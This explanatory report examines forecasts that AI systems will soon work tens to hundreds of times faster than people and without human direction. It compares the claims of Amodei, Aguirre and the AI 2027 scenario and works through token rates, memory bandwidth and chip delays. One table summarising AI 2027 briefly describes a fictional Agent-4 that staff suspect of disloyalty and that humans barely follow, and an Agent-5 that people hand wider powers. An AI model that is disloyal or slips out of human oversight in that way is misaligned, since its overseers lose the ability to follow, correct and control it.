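# Forecasts that AI systems will soon work hundreds of times faster than people and without human direction

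## What is being forecast, and who forecasts it?

A growing number of AI executives, researchers and forecasters expect AI systems that work tens to hundreds of times faster than people and carry out whole projects without human direction. Many expect them by 2027 or 2028. They expect these systems to develop from today's large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. These models can also run software, search the web and write code. People in the field call a model an agent when it uses such tools to work through a task in many steps.

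Much of the forecast's wording comes from three authors or groups. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, defined a level of capability he calls "powerful AI" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and repeated the definition in full in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). The physicist Anthony Aguirre wrote in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that superintelligent systems could operate "hundreds of times faster" than people, and argued that nobody should build them. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), follows a fictional AI company month by month, giving the number of AI copies it runs and how fast they think.

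These forecasters have different aims, which makes it harder to dismiss the forecast as salesmanship. Amodei sells AI, Aguirre wants to stop the most capable kind of it, and the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, says its goal is accurate prediction. But their forecasts are not independent, since both Aguirre's essay and *AI 2027* cite Amodei's first essay and its picture of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

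The forecast combines claims about speed, autonomy and dates, and a person can accept any one of them while rejecting another. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Amodei estimated that the AI systems of that time already worked at 10 to 100 times human speed, because they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. A reader could accept that estimate and still doubt that those systems could do a week's work unsupervised. Aguirre, writing a few months later, thought that most of them could not carry out complex plans that demand high accuracy. A system that finished a month-long project alone, but took a month to do it, would be autonomous but not fast. Someone might also expect both abilities to arrive eventually but think 2027 is far too early.

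### Tokens, copies and the price of speed

A language model reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. It writes them one at a time, and each depends on those before it. The serial speed of one running copy of a model is the number of tokens it produces per second. Companies usually run many copies at once on a shared set of chips, and throughput is the total number of tokens that all the copies produce per second.

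Running more copies of a model at once makes each copy slower. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, worked through an example with 1,000 chips of a type that Dean expected to exist in 2027, running a very large model. A chip has to read the whole model from memory for every token, but one reading can serve many copies. If each chip serves 440 copies, it has to read about 16 terabytes (the model plus its working notes on every copy's text) to write one token for each copy. It can read 720 terabytes a second, so each copy writes 45 tokens a second. The 1,000 chips together run 440,000 copies at that speed.

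Now spread each model over ten chips and let it serve only ten copies. The ten chips together read 7,200 terabytes a second and need about 5.3 per round, so each copy writes roughly 1,350 tokens a second, provided the links between the chips cause no delay. Each copy has become 30 times faster. But only 1,000 copies remain, and the throughput has dropped from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. (Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, had made a similar calculation in 2023 for the models of 2030.)

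Whether faster systems or a larger fleet is better depends on the work. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* give the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person who worked at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, whereas ten ordinary people would be only slightly faster than one. A larger fleet is better for work that splits into separate pieces.

A speed multiple also depends on the human rate used for comparison, and Dean and Aguirre use different rates. Dean treats 500 words a second as 50 times human thinking speed, which makes the human rate 10 words, or about 13 tokens, a second. Aguirre takes about 7 tokens a second as enough to keep up with human thought. Dean's fast copy, at 1,350 tokens a second, is therefore about 100 times faster than a person by Dean's rate and more than 190 times faster by Aguirre's. The same machine could be described as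 "a hundred" or "hundreds" of times faster without any disagreement about the hardware.

### Tens or hundreds?

People expected machine minds to be fast before language models existed. In *Superintelligence*, a short answer to the website Edge's yearly question, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) based this expectation on hardware, arguing that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. Bostrom added that people could copy artificial minds easily, with each copy starting out with everything its predecessors had learned, and that better architectures and learning methods might matter even more than speed. In a 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom named the idea "speed superintelligence". *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, summarises this as a mind that does what a typical human mind can do, only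 much faster.

The factor of a million compares components and does not carry over to whole systems. In Dean's example, the chips spend their time fetching terabytes from memory for each token, and the resulting speedup is about a hundredfold. Today's forecasts predict a much smaller speedup than the argument they developed from.

Amodei's definition is the most careful of them about speed. In it, the computing resources used for training can run millions of copies of the model, a number Amodei matched to the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Each copy takes in information and acts at "roughly 10–100x human speed". The copies can work on unrelated tasks or together, as people would. Amodei adds that the response time of the physical world, or of the software the model uses, may slow the model down, a qualification that quotations tend to leave out.

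Amodei does use the word "hundreds" in the January 2026 essay, in a thought experiment where a country of 50 million geniuses appears somewhere in the world around 2027. He writes that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans, and in the same sentence that the country takes ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He does not reconcile the two numbers. Perhaps "hundreds" refers to raw speed and "ten" to the overall pace once waiting is included, but this is a guess. The range of 10 to 100 seems the fairer statement of the view, because Amodei wrote it as a definition and later repeated it.

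Amodei also expects results to speed up less than thinking does. The 2024 essay predicts that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the usual rate. Amodei was very sceptical that it could make 100 years of progress in one year, because cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

Aguirre comes closest to forecasting "hundreds", but only for superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than even a system that can match top experts at essentially every cognitive task. As a "bare baseline" for imagining superintelligence, Aguirre proposes many such expert systems running at 100 times human speed, and says that it goes up from there. Aguirre describes the expert-level system itself only as "probably much faster" than a human worker. The phrase "hundreds of times faster" comes from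 the essay's executive summary, where no calculation supports it. It reads as an illustration of what lies above human level and should be weighed as one.

*AI 2027* is the most specific of these forecasts. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, builds a series of models, each of which helps build the next. The figures below follow the darker of the story's two endings, in which the company keeps racing to develop AI.

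| Time in the story | Model | Copies | Speed relative to human thinking | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 30 times | Manage teams of copies and judge which research is worth doing |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 | about 50 times | Barely follow the work; safety staff look for signs of disloyalty |
| After an October 2027 vote to keep using it | Agent-4 | 300,000 | 60 times | Supervise through a joint committee of company and government |
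| November and December 2027 | Agent-5 | 400,000 | "100x" | Take its advice and grant it wider powers |

The speeds in the story stay in the tens until the last weeks of 2027, when the figure given is 100, not "hundreds". Even the 100 is loose, because it comes from comparing Agent-5 to the best employee anyone ever had, working at 100 times normal speed.

In the story, thinking speed and the pace of research are separate quantities. Agent-3's copies think 30 times faster than people, yet the company's algorithms improve only 4 times faster than they would without AI, because coding is not the only limit on research. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of past AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power, so overall progress only doubles. By September, the Agent-4 copies think about 50 times faster than people and get through a year of thinking every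 week. Algorithmic progress is also about 50 times faster by then, but the match is close to a coincidence, because progress also depends on there being 300,000 copies, each better at AI research than any human, and is held back by a shortage of computing power for experiments.

These speeds depend on Dean's estimates for a chip that did not exist in April 2025. In the scenario, a leading AI company designs the chip for itself in 2027, with AI doing much of the design work. Dean calls this part of the forecast informed but uncertain, and says it depends far more on the scenario's rapid progress than the estimates of global chip production do. Because the speeds partly result from the scenario's assumptions, they cannot serve as separate evidence for it.

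### What "autonomous" means

Amodei compares autonomous AI to a good employee. The powerful AI he describes can use everything available to a person working from a computer, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It can be given a task that takes hours, days or weeks and do it on its own, "asking for clarification as necessary", so a person still has to set the task and answer its questions.

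Aguirre sets a higher bar in *Keep the Future Human*, where autonomy means independence of action. It comes in degrees, from passive tools that supply information to agents that act with little outside input or oversight. People define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, in many ways. Aguirre proposes to read the letters as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence" and to require independence, breadth, and competence at cognitive work together. Each occurs without the others. A Go program plays better than any human but does nothing else, while the chatbots of early 2025 had breadth but needed constant supervision. Full AGI in this sense would do everything the most capable people do, without needing help or oversight, and could run a company.

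The difference matters when someone announces that an AI system is autonomous. A system that works on new software for three weeks, but stops twice to ask what the customer wants because it cannot continue without an answer, would meet Amodei's definition but not Aguirre's.

In *AI 2027*, AI systems gain autonomy gradually as people have less to add. In March 2027, OpenBrain keeps its engineers because the models lack research taste, or skill at choosing which experiments to run, which is hard to train when feedback is slow. By June, the best human researchers go to bed and wake up to another week's worth of progress. When they suggest an idea, they often learn that the AIs tested it three weeks ago and found it unpromising. By September, the staff relate to Agent-4 roughly as a board of directors does to a company. Agent-5 acts more freely in December, but this time partly because officials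 allow it to. What a system can do unsupervised may differ from what people permit it to do unsupervised, and "without human direction" can mean either.

None of this follows from speed, as a calculation by Aguirre shows. If a task takes 20 steps and every step has to go right, a system that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes correctly with probability 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. Over 100 steps, the probability falls to about 5%. Running the system 50 times faster changes neither probability. A fast system can spend the time it saves on checking its work and trying again, which helps a great deal when mistakes are easy to spot, as when a program crashes, and much less when they are not, as when a research plan was a poor idea from the start.

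### Which dates, and given when

Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, but that it could also take much longer. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that it might still be one to two years away, with a "decent chance" of arriving in that time and a "very strong chance" of arriving within the next few years. Amodei gives two reasons. First, AI abilities have improved smoothly for a decade as developers added computing power and training tasks, and if that continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. Second, AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up the work on its successors, and Amodei thought that in as little as one to two years, one generation of models might build the next by itself. Both reasons are extrapolations, and Amodei acknowledges that the trend may not continue.

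Aguirre's March 2025 essay relies on other people's dates. It cites forecasters with good track records who gave a 25% chance of AGI, "by some definition", within one to two years, and a 50% chance within two to five. The speed of "hundreds" of times faster than people applies to superintelligence, for which those forecasters give no date. Anyone who quotes Aguirre as predicting machines that fast by 2027 is combining the date for AGI with the speed for superintelligence.

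*AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025, puts the decisive events in 2027. In a November 2025 note, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that when they published it, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, but their medians were somewhat later. The medians were later because AGI could be delayed by decades but could hardly arrive much sooner. They therefore thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027.

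By November 2026 several of them had moved their forecasts closer to their own scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, after an estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI progress came out five months ahead of the scenario. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The definition doesn't specify how much faster than people the AI must work, since a company might prefer AI researchers because they are fast, because they are good, or because it can run hundreds of thousands of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that others shortened their timelines in the same weeks, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh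 Patel, and also has a section on the many remaining sceptics. In the defence press, Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported experts saying that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

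## How fast are today's AI systems compared with people?

One way to calculate how many times faster an AI system is than a person is to divide the number of words it produces per minute by the number a person produces. Another is to divide the time a person needs for a task by the time the system needs for it. These methods can give very different answers for the same system, because a model that writes quickly may also write a great deal before it finishes the task.

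### Words per minute

In 2023, Jacob Steinhardt compared the speed of AI models with that of human thought, which Steinhardt took to be 380 words a minute. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, produced about 370 words a minute, so it was no faster than a person. The weaker GPT-3.5 produced about 1,200. Steinhardt timed the models as they counted up from one, stopping them after different numbers of tokens so that the delay at the start would not distort the result.

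At 1.33 tokens to a word, the human rate of 380 words a minute is about 8.4 tokens a second, which falls between Aguirre's rate of 7 and Dean's of about 13. Dividing a model's tokens per second by 8.4 gives its speed as a multiple of the human rate. A model that writes 65 tokens a second produces about 2,930 words a minute, or about 8 times the human rate. A model that writes 170 tokens a second works at about 20 times the human rate, and one that writes 1,000 works at about 119 times.

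The human figure of 380 words a minute is much less certain than it looks in this arithmetic. It comes from Korba's research on inner speech, which found that people think in fragments of a few words rather than whole sentences. The 380 counts only the words in those fragments. Written out as full sentences, the same thoughts came to about 4,200 words a minute. Steinhardt chose 380 partly because people read and listen at similar rates, though they speak more slowly and type more slowly still. The typing rate in the table below, one word a second, comes from the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an online essay comparing chips with brains.

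| What the person is doing | Words per minute | Model at 65 tokens/s | Model at 170 tokens/s | Model at 1,000 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing quickly | 60 | 49 times faster | 128 times | 752 times |
| Speaking | 160 | 18 times | 48 times | 282 times |
| Reading | 300 | 10 times | 26 times | 150 times |
| Thinking, in flashes of words | 380 | 8 times | 20 times | 119 times |
| Thinking, spelled out in full | 4,200 | 0.7 times | 1.8 times | 11 times |

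A model that produces 170 tokens a second is therefore either 128 times faster than a person or not quite twice as fast, depending on the baseline. Typing speed seems a fair baseline when the text is itself the product, such as a long program that somebody would otherwise have to type. It is a poor one for a model's reasoning, because people don't need to type to think.

The number of tokens per word is uncertain too. Steinhardt used 1.33 because OpenAI suggested it, but suspected that 1.5 or even 2 was more realistic. At two tokens per word, every multiple in the table would be about a third lower.

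### Speeds and prices in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the highest-scoring public model in November 2026, writes 103 tokens a second, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page of measurements by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. That is 12 times Steinhardt's human rate. Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030 was 5 times human speed, which Fable 5.2 has passed at its ordinary speed more than three years early. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the same prices for the closest competitor, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

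Customers can also pay for extra speed. According to a blog post by the software developer Simon Willison, in February 2026 Anthropic began offering a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times faster than usual at six times the price ($30 and $150 per million tokens, up from $5 and $25). A few days later OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which wrote 1,000 tokens a second and, after some tuning, more than 1,200. The higher rate is over 140 times human speed by Steinhardt's measure, but OpenAI reached it with a smaller version of its coding model.

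By November, Anthropic's fast mode had become cheaper. For Fable 5.2 it still increases speed by a factor of up to 2.5, but it now costs only twice the standard price, $16 and $80. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, called this "a remarkably good deal". Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported that the standard mode is also up to 30% faster than in the previous version. Both speed figures come from Anthropic and are maximums. If the full factor of 2.5 applied to the measured 103 tokens a second, the fast mode would write about 260 tokens a second, or 31 times human speed.

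OpenAI made the larger jump in August 2026, when it previewed Ultrafast, a service that runs its GPT-5.6 Sol model on Cerebras chips. Cerebras's announcement, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026), reports speeds of up to 750 tokens a second with no loss of quality. That is 89 times Steinhardt's human rate and 56 times Dean's higher one, both well above the 30 times in *AI 2027*'s scenario for March 2027. But the scenario has 200,000 copies running at that multiple, whereas OpenAI opened Ultrafast to a select group of customers and promised to let in more as capacity grew.

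Some weaker models are faster than any of these. In July 2026 the fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* was Mercury 2, at 939 tokens a second, but it was not among the four models with the highest scores. The startup Taalas has built a chip for a single small model from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, and runs it at 17,000 tokens a second, or about 2,000 times human speed, though the model is not superhuman in ability. Even for the far more capable Codex-Spark, speed came with some loss of quality. When Willison asked it for a pelican riding a bicycle, it quickly drew an orange duck whose body had merged with the bicycle frame, while the full-sized model took much longer and drew a recognisable pelican.

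### Timing the same task

Elapsed time is a better measure of how fast work gets done, but comparisons with people are harder to find because most published timings only compare models with each other. Multiplying a model's time by a given speedup still shows how long a person would have to take for that speedup to hold.

Fable 5.2 took an average of 44 minutes per task in the tests that Artificial Analysis uses to rank models, while the median for comparable models was 13 minutes. Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting, where it reasons at greatest length. For it to be 100 times faster than a person, the average task would have to take that person 73 hours, or about nine working days. This is very hard to believe, because the tests mix questions of factual recall with longer jobs in software and science. For it to be ten times faster, the average task would have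 to take a person a little over seven hours, which is at least conceivable for the longer jobs.

Tasks that involve operating a computer look slower still. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of such tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. OpenAI also says that Astra can do many everyday web errands, such as finding a paediatrician or hunting for an apartment, faster than the user could. This may well be true, but the 1.9-fold speedup it reports for web tasks is a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, not with people. For Astra to be ten times faster than people on the OSWorld tasks, a person would have to need most of a working day for each one.

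Cerebras ran Ultrafast and Claude Fable 5 on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 questions that mostly need a doctorate in the right field. Ultrafast finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes and Fable 5 in 78 hours and 27 minutes, with comparable accuracy. That is an average of 16 seconds a question for Ultrafast and 113 for Fable 5, though each question took longer if Cerebras ran several at once. If an expert needed ten minutes a question, Ultrafast would be 37 times faster and Fable 5 would be 5 times faster. The ten minutes is a guess, and the comparison assumes that the experts know the answers, which few people would outside their own subject.

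The same test shows that finishing time can improve less than writing speed. By Cerebras's account, Ultrafast writes 11 times faster than Fable 5, but it finished only 7 times sooner. Martin Alderson, another software developer, illustrates one likely reason with a rough example. An AI agent spends 40 seconds writing, 15 seconds waiting for the software it uses, and 10 seconds waiting for a person to review the result. If the model writes five times faster, the 40 seconds become 8, but the other 25 stay the same, so the whole turn takes 33 seconds instead of 65.

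Direct comparisons between people and machines exist for older kinds of computing, and the results vary enormously. In the discussion of the clock-speed essay, one participant claimed that whenever an AI has managed a task, it has done it far faster than people. Another replied that "far faster" covers very different ratios. A computer multiplies two 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times faster than a person, whereas a language model writing 50 tokens a second was perhaps 20 times faster than somebody typing. Machines have also been slower than people. In 1997 an ordinary home computer needed orders of magnitude more thinking time than the best humans to play chess as well as they did. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to match Garry Kasparov at about that time.

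Chess may be the most relevant case for current AI, because chess programs were slow when they were reaching top human level. They made up for weak judgement by searching for a long time. Today's language models also spend the most time on problems near the limit of their ability. AI systems may therefore be slow at a newly acquired skill, but this need not be permanent, since chess programs now beat people even in fast games.

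### Are tokens thoughts?

Comparing words per minute assumes that a word written by a model accomplishes as much as a word in a person's head. This is doubtful for models that reason at length before they answer. At its highest effort setting, Fable 5.2 takes 232 seconds to begin its answer. At 103 tokens a second, that is enough time for nearly 24,000 tokens of reasoning, or about 18,000 words. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would need 47 minutes to think that many words, about 12 times as long, which explains the multiple of 12. But a person who sees the answer after one minute has it almost three minutes before the model begins to reply.

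When neither side has to wait for anything, the relation is:

speed multiple by time = speed multiple by words × (words the person needs ÷ words the model needs)

A model that writes 12 times faster than a person thinks, but needs 12 times as many words, is no faster at the task. The number of words needed differs a lot between models. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra scored about the same as Claude Opus 5 on a set of coding tests while using a fifth of the tokens. If both wrote at the same speed, Astra would finish writing in a fifth of the time. Astra also used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol, so models can become faster at finishing tasks without writing any faster.

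The objection can also favor the models. Steinhardt pointed out that they are writing as well as thinking, and that people take much longer to write some things, such as code or an argument with references, than to think about them. For that kind of work, 380 words a minute overstates a person's speed.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues that a chip's clock speed is a poor measure of how fast an AI thinks, because nothing useful happens in one clock tick. Neurons fire up to about 100 times a second and a modern AI chip ticks about a billion times a second, so people sometimes conclude that AI must think millions of times faster. Bostrom's factor of a million for artificial neurons is the same kind of comparison. An A100, a chip Nvidia released in 2020, takes about 4.5 microseconds to multiply even small matrices (the grids of numbers that a model computes with), and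 about 100 microseconds to do it efficiently. A typical language model has around 100 layers, each needing at least two multiplications that must happen one after the other. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second.

That figure is out of date. Fable 5.2 writes twice as fast, and Ultrafast writes 15 times as fast. The reasoning about clocks has held up better, because Er attributes Ultrafast's speed to keeping the whole model in memory on the chips, so that data travels a shorter distance, rather than to a faster clock.

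The essay also estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, whereas a language model of the time used between 10¹¹ and 10¹² to produce one token. Dividing the brain's figure by 8.4 tokens a second gives about 10¹⁴ operations for each token of human thought, or roughly 100 to 1,000 times as many as the model used. This ratio doesn't measure how much better a human thought is, because the brain uses many of those operations for seeing, moving and keeping the body going, and the estimate of its computing power is rough. But the ratio does make it less surprising that a model might need thousands of words to match one human idea.

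Models near the top of the rankings, and not only small, weak ones, can now produce text at 10 to 100 times human speed, the range Amodei gives. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored level with GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index in September 2026, and on Cerebras's chips it writes at 89 times Steinhardt's figure for human speed. To do a job 89 times faster than a person, though, Sol would have to use no more words than the person and never wait for software or for someone's reply. Some tasks still take the best models 40 minutes, which suggests that they are a long way from that speedup on hard work.

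## Could the strongest models run hundreds of times faster than people?

Using Steinhardt's figure of 8.4 tokens a second for a person, a model running 200 times faster would have to write about 1,700 tokens a second, or one every 0.6 milliseconds. The calculations for a token take much less time than that, but it is difficult to read data from memory and pass results between chips quickly enough.

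### How a model produces one token

Each layer of a language model contains several large grids of numbers, called weights. When a user sends text, the chips first process all of its tokens together and store some of the results for later use. Then, for each token of the answer, they multiply a list of numbers by the weights of each layer in turn, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer.

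For each token, a model does about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each could run on an H100, a chip NVIDIA released in 2022. The chip can do up to 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at that precision, so the arithmetic for one token takes 0.07 milliseconds. But the chip must also read all 70 gigabytes of weights from memory at 3.3 terabytes a second, which takes 21 milliseconds, or 300 times longer. The model therefore can't write more than 47 tokens a second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the general rule that the highest speed is the memory bandwidth (how much data the chip can read per second) divided by the size of the weights.

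About 300 copies can share each reading before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading does, if their texts are short.

To make one copy faster, engineers split each grid across many chips, so that each chip reads only its own part. With 24 chips, the reading takes less than a millisecond. But each chip then has only part of the result, so the chips must exchange their parts and add them up before the next multiplication can start. The chips exchange little data, so the fixed delay in each exchange is a larger problem than the time spent sending the data. According to Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, sending the data takes most of the time only when an exchange involves more than about 10 megabytes, which would mean 500 or more copies per chip. With one common method, an exchange takes 30 microseconds even if the chips send a single byte.

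### Turning many slow copies into one fast copy

In 2022, Steinhardt calculated how much speed a developer could gain by running fewer copies of a model. The calculation assumes that the chips spend as much time calculating as moving data, and that each chip holds a square block of weights, which it applies to a batch of copies. If the developer divides both the side of the block and the number of copies in the batch by k, each chip does k³ times fewer calculations, because the block has two sides and the batch has also shrunk, but it moves only k² times less data. Moving data now takes longer than calculating, so each step takes 1/k² as long, and the chips calculate for only 1/k of that time. The developer therefore replaces k³ copies with one that runs k² times faster, and total output falls by a factor of k.

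With k = 5, 125 copies working at 5 times human speed become one copy working at 125 times human speed. The total amount of text produced falls by a factor of 5, from that of 625 people to that of 125. In Dean's example for *AI 2027*, making each copy 30 times faster cuts throughput by a factor of 15, whereas under Steinhardt's rule it would fall by a factor of only 5.5.

In 2023, Steinhardt used the rule to forecast how fast models would be in 2030. The central estimate was 5 times human speed, with even odds that the true figure would be between 0.5 and 20 times. Steinhardt thought a developer could reach 125 times human speed by paying five times as much per operation. The estimate of 5 was partly a guess about demand, since Steinhardt expected customers to gain little from higher speeds.

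Steinhardt knew that the trade would stop working once fixed delays took up most of the time, but left them out of the calculation.

### Delays between chips

If the trade had no limit, a company could make a model four times faster each time it doubled the price per token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, asked why nobody was selling models that fast, and found the answer in the delays. Each exchange takes longer when more chips take part. In a simplified version of Erdil's model,

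time per token = E × 2t × (√N − 1) + M ÷ (N × B)

Here N is the number of chips, E the number of exchanges per token, t the delay between two neighbouring chips, M the size of the weights and B the memory bandwidth of one chip. Adding chips makes the second term smaller but the first one larger, so speed peaks at some number of chips, however much a buyer can spend. A model with 70 billion two-byte weights, 320 exchanges per token and a one-microsecond delay is fastest on 26 H100s, at 234 tokens a second. On 100 chips, it slows to about 160 tokens a second. For GPT-4, going by an unofficial account of its design, the top speed is 56 tokens a second, less than 7 times human speed.

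With the best number of chips, the time per token is roughly

3 × (E × t)^(2/3) × (M ÷ B)^(1/3)

Speed therefore rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so a tenfold speedup would take 1,000 times the bandwidth. Model size matters more than the formula seems to imply, because larger models also have more layers and so need more exchanges. Erdil concluded that speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights, so a model would have to be about 100 times smaller to run ten times faster, such as 7 billion weights instead of 700 billion.

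Both rules match measurements reasonably well. Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at their fastest. The largest has 68 times as many weights as the smallest and took 8 times as long, which is very close to the square root of 68. Chips from the company Groq had 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100 but ran models only two to three times faster, and the cube root of 24 is 2.9.

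Reducing the delay may be an easier way to gain speed than increasing bandwidth alone. Under the formula, making the delay 32 times shorter has the same effect as 1,000 times the bandwidth, and so does improving both tenfold.

How fast large models can run therefore depends heavily on how short the delays can get, and estimates differ. Erdil's full model adds about 7 microseconds to start each exchange and 4 to start each calculation. Over 320 exchanges, these delays add up to 3.5 milliseconds, which would limit a language model to about 290 tokens a second even if reading the weights took no time. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) instead assume 1.5 microseconds per exchange for large groups of chips. They calculate that 128 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, could run Llama 3.1 405B at 743 tokens a second with a text of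 128,000 tokens. Erdil's maximum for the same model on H100s is 122 tokens a second. Most of the difference comes from the delays, since a Blackwell chip in the NVIDIA calculation has only slightly more memory bandwidth than an H100. That calculation leaves out delays caused by software, so 743 is an upper limit.

Ordinary systems are still closer to Erdil's assumptions. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a similar model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese AI model, on NVIDIA chips. It found a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step, which allows at most 200 steps a second.

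This matters for *AI 2027* because Dean's example of a copy that writes 1,350 tokens a second assumes no delay between chips. If the model had 100 layers with four exchanges each, and each exchange took one microsecond, the copy's speed would fall to about 880 tokens a second. If each exchange took 11 microseconds, the sum of Erdil's two start-up times, the speed would fall to about 200 tokens a second. By Dean's measure of human thinking, the copy would be 15 times faster than a person instead of 100 times.

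### Ways to go faster

Speculative decoding lets a model produce more than one token per step. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The large model keeps the predictions before the first one it rejects, and replaces that one. The rejection rule ensures that the text has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. Erdil found that large models accepted 70% to 90% of the predictions. At 80%, a pass yields at most five tokens on average, however many the small model predicts. Running the small model also takes time, and Erdil put the gain at about a factor of two. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best current methods give a factor of three, which would turn 200 steps a second into 600 tokens a second.

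Developers can also reduce the number of exchanges. Some models calculate the two halves of each layer at the same time, which can cut the exchanges per layer from four to two. By Erdil's formula, this can make the model about 1.6 times faster. *SiFAR* (2026), one of several recent efforts to shorten the time per token on ordinary chips, changes the exchange so that chips can combine their results without first synchronising.

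Sparse models are faster for their size. They consist of many parts, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Erdil estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model with 671 billion weights, can reach 215 tokens a second on H100s, compared with 122 for Llama 3.1 405B, which is smaller but dense. The advantage shrinks as more copies share the chips, because the copies use different experts. If each token uses one expert in twenty, a single copy reads 5% of the experts per step, ten copies together read about 40%, and 100 copies read nearly all of them.

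The largest gains so far have come from chips that keep the weights in on-chip memory, which is extremely fast but takes up a lot of space. NVIDIA now sells racks of Groq's chips as the Groq 3 LPX. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026), each rack has 256 chips, with 128 gigabytes of memory and 40 petabytes a second of bandwidth in total. That is about 70 times the bandwidth of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, but only a hundredth of the memory. A model with a trillion weights of half a byte each would fill four Groq racks before storing any notes on a text. NVIDIA therefore combines the two kinds of rack, with the ordinary chips processing the text so far and the Groq chips doing most of the work of writing.

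In August 2026, NVIDIA reported that this system ran Gemma 4 31B at 3,400 tokens a second with 100,000 tokens of text, or 405 times human speed. But Gemma has only 31 billion weights. Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) gives a target of up to 1,500 tokens a second for agents, on systems built for models with a trillion weights.

Cerebras makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, so data that would normally pass between chips can stay on one piece of silicon. This shortens delays and raises bandwidth. Cerebras (2026) spread Kimi K2.6, a sparse model with a trillion weights, across several wafers and added speculative decoding. Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens a second, nearly seven times the speed of the fastest service on ordinary chips.

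Models can also run much faster than usual on ordinary chips. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that OpenAI runs Astra on Blackwell chips at up to eight times the speed of its standard mode. A model's usual speed therefore depends partly on how much its owner chooses to spend, and is a poor guide to how fast it could run.

| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speed | Basis |
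|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 H100s, with speculative decoding | 122 | 15 | Calculated by Erdil |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 128 Blackwell chips | 657 | 78 | Calculated by Davies and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 128 Blackwell chips | 743 | 88 | Calculated by Davies and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.6, a trillion weights | Cerebras wafers | 981 | 117 | Measured by Artificial Analysis |
| Large models of 2025 | Faster memory or whole wafers | 1,500 to 2,800 | 179 to 333 | Calculated by Davies and colleagues |
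| Gemma 4 31B | Groq 3 LPX with ordinary chips | 3,400 | 405 | Measured by Artificial Analysis |

A model with a trillion weights can thus already think 100 times faster than a person, and 200 or 300 times looks achievable with hardware that companies are building now. Whether the strongest models can run this fast depends on their size, which their owners keep secret. As Er points out, larger models are slower because they need more computing and data movement. By the square-root rule, a model four times the size of Kimi K2.6 would run at about half its speed on the same hardware.

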